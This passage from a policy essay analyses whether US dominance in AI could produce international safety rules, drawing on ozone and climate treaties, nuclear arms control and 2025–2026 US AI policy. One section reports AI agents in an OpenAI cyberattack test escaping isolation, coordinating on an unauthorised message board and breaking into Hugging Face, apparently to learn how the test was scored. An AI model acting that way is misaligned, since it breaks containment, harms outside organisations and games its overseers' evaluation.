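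Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also of RAND, studied when an AI race might lead to a preventive attack. A state's incentive to attack depends on how much power it expects to lose, how far an attack could prevent that loss, and how much harm the state would suffer from attacking. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and attacking would do it 15 units of harm but halve the chance of that dominance. The state gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance without an attack is above 30%. If the risk of war raises the harm from attacking to 40 units, the chance has to be above 80%. If an attack that does the state 15 units of harm would reduce the chance by only a tenth, it is never worthwhile.

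Supporters of sabotage deterrence can reply that even an uncertain threat might make a leader more cautious, and that covert sabotage carries less risk than bombing. But past attacks on weapons programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq responded by starting a secret weapons programme. An AI project that survived an attack might likewise become more secretive and more urgent.

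Any country that feared sabotage would have a reason to hide its data centres and disclose less about its progress, which would make safety inspections harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to be more open about their AI projects so that rivals don't attack by mistake. Such openness makes sense if both states want restraint, but the same information would help an attacker choose its target.

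### Which states have reason to balance

China meets most of the conditions that have led states to balance against a stronger power. It needs no partners, is only months behind the United States in AI, and faces export controls that threaten its growth. It does not yet have to fear for its survival, because its nuclear weapons still deter an attack. Its chip programme is the clearest example of balancing, but commercial motives explain its open-weight models at least as well as balancing does.

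Most American allies meet few of these conditions. They are too far behind to catch up soon, they benefit from American technology, and many worry more about China or Russia than about the United States. Some are reducing their dependence on the United States, but there is no sign of them forming a coalition with China. If the United States withheld chips from an ally during a trade dispute, that could change allies' thinking faster than any further growth in the American lead.

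## Whether the dominant power wants rules

Even if no coalition forms against the United States, its power will produce safety rules only if its government wants them. The government can just as easily use chip licences and market access to win customers for American technology, or to discourage other countries from regulating it. In the 1920s, the United States had the means to lead the world economy but raised tariffs instead.

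### Why a dominant state might limit itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry explained in *After Victory* (2001) why a dominant state might accept rules that bind it. He studied the settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war is unusually powerful but can expect its advantage to shrink. If it uses its power only for quick gains, others will resist and will rewrite the rules when they can.

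The dominant state can instead offer weaker states a bargain. It agrees to work through institutions that limit its freedom and give weaker states a say, and they accept its leadership and most of the rules it prefers. Weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned. The dominant state spends less on coercion, and its preferred rules may outlast its dominance. Ikenberry thought democracies could make this offer more credibly, because foreigners can see how a democracy makes decisions and can lobby it.

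Suppose a state that refuses shared rules gains 10 a year while it is dominant and 2 a year afterwards, when others write the rules without it. Under shared rules it would gain 7 a year while dominant and 6 a year afterwards. If it expects to be dominant for 10 of the next 20 years, accepting shared rules is worth 130 and refusing them is worth 120. If it expects to be dominant for 15 years, accepting is worth 135 and refusing is worth 160. A government that looks just four years ahead would refuse, because it would gain 40 in that time instead of 28.

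By this reasoning, a lead of about seven months in AI should make the bargain attractive to the United States. But some officials may expect AI to speed up its own development so much that nobody ever catches the leader. They would then see no need to prepare for a time when the United States has lost its lead.

Critics of Ikenberry, such as Randall Schweller, thought the Soviet threat explained American restraint after 1945 better than foresight did. A dominant state also has a reason to favour rules for everyone but itself, since no other state can easily make it comply. The United States backed the international tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which were unlikely to try Americans, but refused to join the International Criminal Court, which might try them. It also persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. A dominant state has more reason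 to exempt itself when it would bear most of the cost of a rule, and a limit on frontier training would fall mainly on American companies.

### Why the United States led on ozone and stayed out on climate

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compared two environmental treaties to find out when the United States accepts the costs of such agreements. It led the negotiations for the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

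In the mid-1970s Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, suggested in 1974 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. American demand for aerosol sprays soon fell by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most CFC sprays. European governments resisted similar rules, and Britain was protecting a major producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. When the United States began to push for international controls in 1983, it asked other countries only to copy a ban it already had.

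The United States pushed for much stricter limits on CFCs after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It proposed a 95% cut, the Europeans proposed a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut. The US Senate approved the resulting treaty unanimously.

On climate, the Senate voted 95–0 in 1997 against any agreement that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol exempted them. President Clinton's government signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

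Sunstein set out what American officials or prominent economists expected each treaty to do for the United States:

| | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if only the United States complied | +1,352 | −325 |

The United States would have gained from complying with the ozone treaty even if no other country had. The Environmental Protection Agency expected that, without controls, more than five million additional Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, would have reduced warming by only about 0.03 °C by 2100, according to the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. It required modest cuts and left out China and India.

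Sunstein didn't endorse any of these figures, and he noted that the EPA may have wanted the ozone treaty to look good. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost of Kyoto ran from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. The ozone benefits also rest on a low discount rate, which gives more weight to harm in the distant future. But the ozone treaty would still have been worth its cost with a hundredth of the estimated benefits, while the benefits of Kyoto would have had to be 27 times as large to match its cost.

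National self-interest also helps explain why Europe was keener on Kyoto. Germany accepted an 8% cut when its emissions had already fallen by 10%, mostly because East German industry had collapsed.

National totals don't show who gains and loses within each country. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had first attacked the science, but it changed its position in 1986 as it made progress on substitutes. It could then expect to sell them abroad if other countries also restricted CFCs. No comparable group of large American companies stood to gain from Kyoto. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that climate change is a much harder problem than ozone depletion because far more activities cause it. That is a fair objection to treating the two as a controlled comparison, but it also helps explain why the expected costs differed so much.

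Party politics also affect whether the dominant power wants rules. The United States joined the later Paris Agreement on climate in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, while the costs and benefits to Americans hardly changed that quickly.

For AI, shared testing methods look more like the ozone treaty, because they cost little and companies that already test their models would lose nothing if rivals had to do the same. A limit on the pace of AI development that left out China would look more like Kyoto to American senators. They could see a limit that included China much more favorably, since it would also slow the main rival.

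### American positions on international AI rules

The United States has been wary of international AI rules for most of the time since 2020, though less so under President Biden. France and Canada proposed the Global Partnership on AI, a group meant to support research and share expertise. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, the United States became the last G7 country to join, and it obtained a clause that barred the group from developing norms.

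In 2023 the Biden administration signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and that September it signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. None of this committed the United States to much, because the declaration and the resolution were not binding and the treaty would need approval by two-thirds of the Senate.

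President Trump changed course when he returned to office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the only joint statement. *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025) reports that the administration had stopped key AI policy staff from attending, including someone who had planned a panel there. In his speech, Vice President Vance said "America" 20 times and "collaboration" once. Britain did not sign either, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of how dominant states behave.

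The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused several international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and recommended exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies. It also urged those allies to adopt tighter export controls. The administration was therefore willing to accept international rules that restricted China, but not ones that restricted American developers.

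In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The following February, the General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. An advisory panel costs American companies almost nothing, so Sunstein's kind of calculation does not explain this vote well. Washington seems to have feared that the UN would go on to write rules. It was more willing to accept voluntary promises, and that same month it endorsed a non-binding declaration at the next AI summit, in New Delhi.

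The United States also put pressure on the European Union. In April 2025 the American mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission to object to its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. In August Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In November the Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to tell how much the American pressure mattered.

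### The case for leading without treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that American leadership will do more for AI safety than any treaty. They point out that people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means even within one country, so a worldwide agreement would either be vague or impose some governments' values on others. They also doubt that anyone could enforce it. Inspectors can look for nuclear materials, which are scarce and hard to move, but to check an AI system they might need its code and training data, which companies and governments are unlikely to hand over to rivals.

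McBride and Thierer expect states to cheat on a treaty when their security is at stake, and they expect a treaty never to bind authoritarian states. So they think it would hold back only the countries that obeyed it. If the United States accepted limits, China could catch up with or overtake it, and would then have more influence over how the world uses AI.

Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, agrees that the United States should lead but thinks it cannot do so alone. Other countries will write their own rules anyway, and the United States cannot influence those rules if it stays out of the discussions. She points out that building the best AI does not guarantee that other countries will adopt it, especially if Chinese models are free. She wants Washington to take part in setting technical standards and to keep investing in the international network of AI safety institutes.

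McBride and Thierer are most persuasive about agreements that would require inspectors to read a company's code. Their argument is weaker for limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips in data centres that inspectors can find. The American government assumes in its export controls that it can track those chips. An agreement that delayed a rival's dangerous project by a year could also be worth having, even if the rival eventually broke it.

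They also wrote in January 2025 that fears about AI and weapons were exaggerated. American companies' models have since begun to break into other organisations' computers during tests. A country that leads in AI will usually be the first to build systems that can do this, but leading does nothing by itself to contain them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke out of the test and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

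Chip controls against China could not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into other organisations' computers, and neither could a treaty that left American developers alone. The danger came from a leading laboratory in the dominant country, before it had released anything. An American rule on how developers isolate agents during tests might have helped, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them and failed. An outside inspector might have caught the failure or pressed the company to act on warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the break-ins began.

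No federal official had a clear duty to inspect OpenAI's tests. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan as saying, after the president's June order on voluntary testing, that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems. California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

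### How much of the frontier an American law would cover

The best argument for dominance is that one government could regulate most of the developers that matter. About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and so are the companies with the most capable models. An American law would not require foreign agreement or cross-border inspections. It would need only ordinary majorities in Congress and the president's signature, whereas a treaty needs the votes of 67 of 100 senators. If the four or five leading developers were each in a different country, each government would hesitate to act before the others.

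The ozone case suggests how much an American AI law would achieve alone. American officials expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, by 10.4% if only the United States acted, and by 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, they expected American action alone to make almost no difference, reducing the loss from 50% to 49%, because other countries' emissions would grow. An American AI law would similarly do most of its good early on. Chinese developers are six to eight months behind, so this early period could last less than a year for any given capability, unless China adopted similar rules or the American lead grew.

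A domestic law could also change what American companies want from other countries. Once DuPont faced restrictions at home, it had less to lose from an international agreement and more to gain from restrictions on its competitors. American AI companies that had to pay for audits and wait for approval would have the same reason to want those requirements applied to foreign rivals.

### The White House Accord

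The Trump administration moved towards oversight in 2026, but at first only through voluntary agreements. It had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on its first day, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes its first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety efforts. In May 2026 the administration signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls a sharp change. The president's June order on vetting models before release explicitly ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

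After the summer's security failures, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should have:

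- Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems.
- A separate internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the controls too.
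- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company acts on them.

Large banks organise their risk management in roughly this way, and it addresses real weaknesses. OpenAI's board might have intervened before July if it had received an outside auditor's report on how the company isolated its agents.

But the companies don't have to do any of it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The Accord also doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects it to leave the race between companies unchanged.

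Supporters can reasonably say that a voluntary agreement took effect at once, while a law might have taken years. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Congress could later make compulsory, and the text allows for future "laws or regulations". The people who signed it disagreed about how much it had settled. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

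### From voluntary promises towards law

The administration has tightened its approach since then. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance and the treasury secretary are also members. The force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That adds a deadline to one of the Accord's four layers, though Congress has passed nothing to back it up.

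Proposals in Congress have also become stricter. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Senate draft would also have overridden state laws.

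None of the three main proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways that Hashim and colleagues set out:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability when models harm third parties | Yes |
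| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before each advanced model's release | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI require a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or the resources it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's own testing programme.

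Most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, more than twice as long as the current American lead over China. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development much sooner. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

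### What changes when the government does

Dominance makes the world's AI rules depend heavily on elections in one country. Suppose four countries each have a quarter of frontier AI development, and each has an independent 50% chance of adopting strict rules. Strict rules then have a 31% chance of covering at least three-quarters of the frontier and a 31% chance of covering a quarter or less. If one country has three-quarters of the development and the others share the rest, both chances rise to 50%. The average coverage is the same, but very good and very bad results become more likely.

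American policy has already shifted sharply both toward and away from AI rules. Trump could end Biden's order on his first day because it was only an executive order, and the next president could abolish the Super Intelligence Force just as quickly. A company could abandon the Accord even without a change of president. A law would last longer, since Congress would have to repeal it, but a hostile president could still appoint a regulator who seldom enforced it. State laws offer some protection against federal reversals. California, where many of the leading developers are based, has required them since 2026 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

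These reversals also weaken the bargain that Ikenberry described. When an ally builds its own rules around an American standard, much of that work is wasted if the next president drops the standard, so the ally may prefer a weaker one that several governments support. China has a similar reason to hesitate over an agreement with the United States, particularly one that depends on one president's promise.

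Public opinion could make stricter policy last. A poll for the news site Transformer found that American voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Both Republicans and Democrats now sponsor safety legislation. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, two months before the presidential election.

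## One nuclear power, then two, and what this implies for American-Chinese AI agreements

Even a strict American law would leave Chinese developers free to build equally dangerous systems some months later. Washington would need Beijing's agreement to cover them. The closest precedent for rivals negotiating over a dangerous technology is the atomic bomb. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed putting the bomb under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1968, when both countries had thousands of warheads, they sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of the world has since joined.

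More than the number of nuclear powers changed in those 22 years, so we can't conclude from this history alone that a monopoly prevents agreement and that two rivals of similar strength can reach one.

### What the United States offered in 1946

In March 1946 an American government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. National governments could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any uranium plant outside the Authority would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

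The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, it would still need perhaps a year to make bombs. Everyone would know about the seizure, and other countries would have plants of their own.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators, and no member of the Security Council could veto them. The Baruch Plan had a strict order:

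1. Countries would agree on the treaty and its penalties.
2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, and take control of dangerous plants.
3. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its remaining knowledge of how to make them.

Baruch gave no date for the American concessions. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out most of the controls afterwards. The United States, the only country with any bombs, would have destroyed them before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

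The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the vote had no effect.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of concessions was a serious problem for Moscow. The survey would have shown the Americans where the Soviet Union's uranium and some of its most important factories were, while American bombers could still reach them. If the arrangement then collapsed, the United States could resume making bombs at once, while the Soviet Union would have lost years of work.

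Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a general version of this difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information can help an enemy plan an attack. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also make an attack easier, the two states will not sign an agreement, even if both would like fewer weapons.

The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted, because most UN members were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow. Without a Soviet veto, the United States could have used the Authority and its penalties for its own ends. The United States also made agreement harder that summer by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July and passing a law in August that stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

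Better terms might not have changed the result. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. He had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, and his spies were already supplying American designs. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, the failure in 1946 is weak evidence about the effects of monopolies in general.

### How two superpowers reached the Non-Proliferation Treaty

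By the early 1960s, Britain and France had joined the United States and the Soviet Union as nuclear powers. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be as many as 25 by the 1970s. China tested a bomb in 1964.

West Germany was the main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, partly so that West Germans would feel less need for their own bomb. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed such a fleet. The United States dropped the idea, and by the end of 1966 negotiators had agreed on the central bargain, under which nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and other states would not acquire them. The superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet settled it.

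Other governments then demanded something in return. The final Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty would last 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. Countries began to sign in July 1968, and it took effect in 1970.

This required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan. The two rivals found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than on limits for themselves. Neither had to give up any warheads, and only states without nuclear weapons had to accept international inspections.

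### Whether one power or two did the work

Coe and Vaynman argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Nonproliferation Treaty worked like a cartel, in which rival companies cooperate to keep others out of their market. Both superpowers could influence weaker states more easily if those states had no bomb. Together, they could offer protection and civilian technology to states that complied and pressure those that did not. The theory explains why most countries accepted such an unequal treaty and why it appeared when it did.

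In August 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop a suspected South African nuclear test. The Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, Western governments pressed South Africa, and the test did not take place. Moscow had good intelligence but little influence in Pretoria, where Washington and its allies had more. The cooperation only delayed South Africa, which went on to build six bombs in secret.

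Francis Gavin gives the United States more of the credit. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues from the history of American policy that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim from 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting an open world economy. The United States pursued this aim against friends as well as enemies, with methods ranging from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions, sabotage and threats of attack. It even worked with the Soviet Union to limit the nuclear options of West Germany, an American ally.

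Gavin's evidence fits the idea of a determined dominant state well, because American efforts began before the Soviet Union had a bomb and continued after it collapsed. But American officials often found they could not act alone. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested its bomb the next year.

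In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller used statistics to test whether American sanctions prevent nuclear proliferation. He argued that they deter governments with a lot to lose from starting weapons programmes. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way, but Miller considered this record misleading because the sanctions actually imposed fall on the isolated governments that care least about them.

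In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology, which made the threat of sanctions more credible. Miller analysed countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that, from the late 1970s, those that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a weapons programme. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which had started programmes before the threat was credible but yielded to American pressure because they relied on the United States for their defence.

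In these findings, American power restrained countries that depended on the United States, but Washington needed Soviet help, or at least Soviet restraint, to deal with countries that did not. In AI, the same reasoning suggests that the United States could by itself press South Korea or the Gulf states to adopt safety rules, but China could undercut it by supplying models to any country that objected. China itself resembles the isolated states in Miller's data in that it has already started its programme and has planned for sanctions.

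### Time, crises and other states

The number of nuclear powers may have mattered less than these studies suggest, because other changes could also have made agreement easier. Stalin died in 1953. American spy satellites began returning photographs in 1960, and each side could soon check some of what the other was doing without sending inspectors. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests.

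Other states also pushed for nonproliferation. Ireland had campaigned for a treaty since 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted the Irish resolution in 1961. Latin American governments, led by Mexico, agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, before the superpowers had finished their treaty. Many countries did not want a bomb, or did not want their neighbours to have one, and they would have had those interests however many superpowers there were.

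The treaty also did well after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. China and France joined in 1992, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons on their territory. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. But India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. One dominant power could evidently maintain and even expand the regime, but could not impose it on states determined to resist.

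The two superpowers seem to have been able to reach the treaty because neither could stop the spread of nuclear weapons without the other, and the Cuban missile crisis seems to have given them a reason to hurry. Waiting for a similar crisis in AI would be a poor plan, because nobody can be sure that the first one would be as survivable.

### Why a rising state cannot easily make promises

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described a deeper problem with such bargains, which he called a *commitment problem*. If a state is about to become much stronger, its promise to be generous later is hard to believe, because it will then be able to demand better terms and no court can hold it to its word.

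Suppose two states divide 100 units of benefit in each of two years. If they fight, the winner takes everything from that year on, and each side loses 10 units. The weakening state has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 10 next year, since fighting next year would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10. That totals 110, so it attacks now. Giving the weakening state 70 a year would have left both states better off than war, but the rising state would have no reason to keep giving that much once it was strong.

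It is unclear which country is rising in AI. If the American lead is going to shrink, as the American nuclear monopoly was going to in 1946, Washington has a reason to make a deal soon and Beijing has a reason to wait. If AI speeds up its own development and the leader pulls away, China would want guarantees soon, and American promises would be the ones that are hard to believe. Officials in the two countries may disagree about which of these will happen, making terms even harder to settle.

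### Bargaining from a clear lead or from near-equality

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should win a clear lead and then offer China a deal. He expected Chinese leaders to have little choice but to negotiate once they saw that they could not win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty between near-equals would be unstable because either side could quickly gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.

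Others draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War, that only states of nearly equal power can agree. The first treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear forces came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. When one state is clearly ahead, it has little reason to limit itself, and the weaker state has little to offer in exchange.

A simple example combines both arguments. Suppose the United States promises China benefits worth 30 a year for ten years if China stops racing, but China fears that the United States will break the promise after two years. If China can no longer compete by then, it will get only 5 a year afterwards, but if it has kept its laboratories and chips, it can resume racing.

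| China's position | Racing for ten years | Deal, if kept | Deal, if broken and China cannot resume | Deal, if broken and China resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 280 | 300 | 100 | 284 |
| Moderately behind | 200 | 300 | 100 | 220 |
| Far behind | 80 | 300 | 100 | 124 |

Aschenbrenner's argument holds in the bottom row, where a country is far behind. That country does better by accepting even if it expects betrayal, because it has so little to gain from racing. If China is only moderately behind and could not resume racing, it should accept only if it thinks the promise is at least 50% likely to last. If it is nearly equal, the figure rises to 90%.

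But the last column suggests that being able to resume racing without having lost much ground matters more than near-equality. If China could do that, it would do better in every row by accepting. The Baruch Plan would not have left the Soviet Union in that position, because it would have given up its programme while the Americans kept their knowledge. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did so for both superpowers, since they kept their arsenals. The United States had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968, but each could destroy the other.

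The numbers are invented, and they leave out China's option of sabotaging a project it cannot match. They also depend on the United States offering the deal, but a government that thinks it is winning may see no reason to compensate its rival for stopping. At the September summit, Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents, but according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

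The United States led China by six to eight months early this year, which puts China somewhere between the top two rows. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depends on a lead that the United States does not have, and on Chinese leaders recognising that lead before they do something desperate.

Fearon has more recently given a reason to think the stakes are lower. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely attack another. A defender could hide its weapons among decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver its bombs in other ways, and an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, China would remain safe from invasion after losing the AI race, so an American promise not to attack it would be easier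 to believe. In the same volume, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they fear, so a government that wrongly believes its missiles are about to become useless might still strike.

### What inspectors could verify

A promise is easier to accept when you can check that it is being kept. For AI, the most developed proposals check how countries use their chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out one such proposal. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and each developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would then check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the declared runs.

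They would not need to examine many. If a country used 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This holds whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million, but only if inspectors sample from all of them. Smuggling may account for about a third of China's AI compute, and a government that had hidden those chips from American customs officers would probably not show them to American inspectors. A useful agreement would have to begin with an amnesty for smuggled chips, or some other way to count the chips each side already has.

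Checks on training would do little to assure China about how the United States used the AI it had already built. An inspector can confirm that a data centre did not train a new model last month, but would find it much harder to confirm that nobody is using an existing one to plan cyberattacks. Mueller's chapter suggests offering benefits, such as shared technology, to make attacking less attractive than leaving things as they are. Benefits delivered early would help more than those due much later. In the example above, the United States could make its offer safer by letting China keep what it had already received, and by asking for restraint in small steps that China could reverse.

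### The proposal for an AI cartel

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe took the idea of collusion further in their chapter of the RAND volume. They think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and both are spread throughout the economy. To check that a country was using AI only for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to see many of its military and commercial secrets, which no major power is likely to allow.

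They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members could agree on watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware for military systems, or particular safety protocols. Inspectors could then look for military systems without searching everything else. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products, shut non-members out of valuable markets, and help pay for compliance.

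The proposal looks most workable for things like drones, where a military version could carry a special chip. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, because a model that can find a weakness in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find it for an attacker. Armed forces also have an obvious reason to avoid labelling their weapons. And a cartel needs its members to control the supply, which is difficult when people can download a strong Chinese model and remove any mark it carries.

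### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The actual negotiations are far more modest than any of these plans. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed there to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That is a good reason for Washington to take part, but Moscow said it distrusted inspectors because they could gather the same kind of information.

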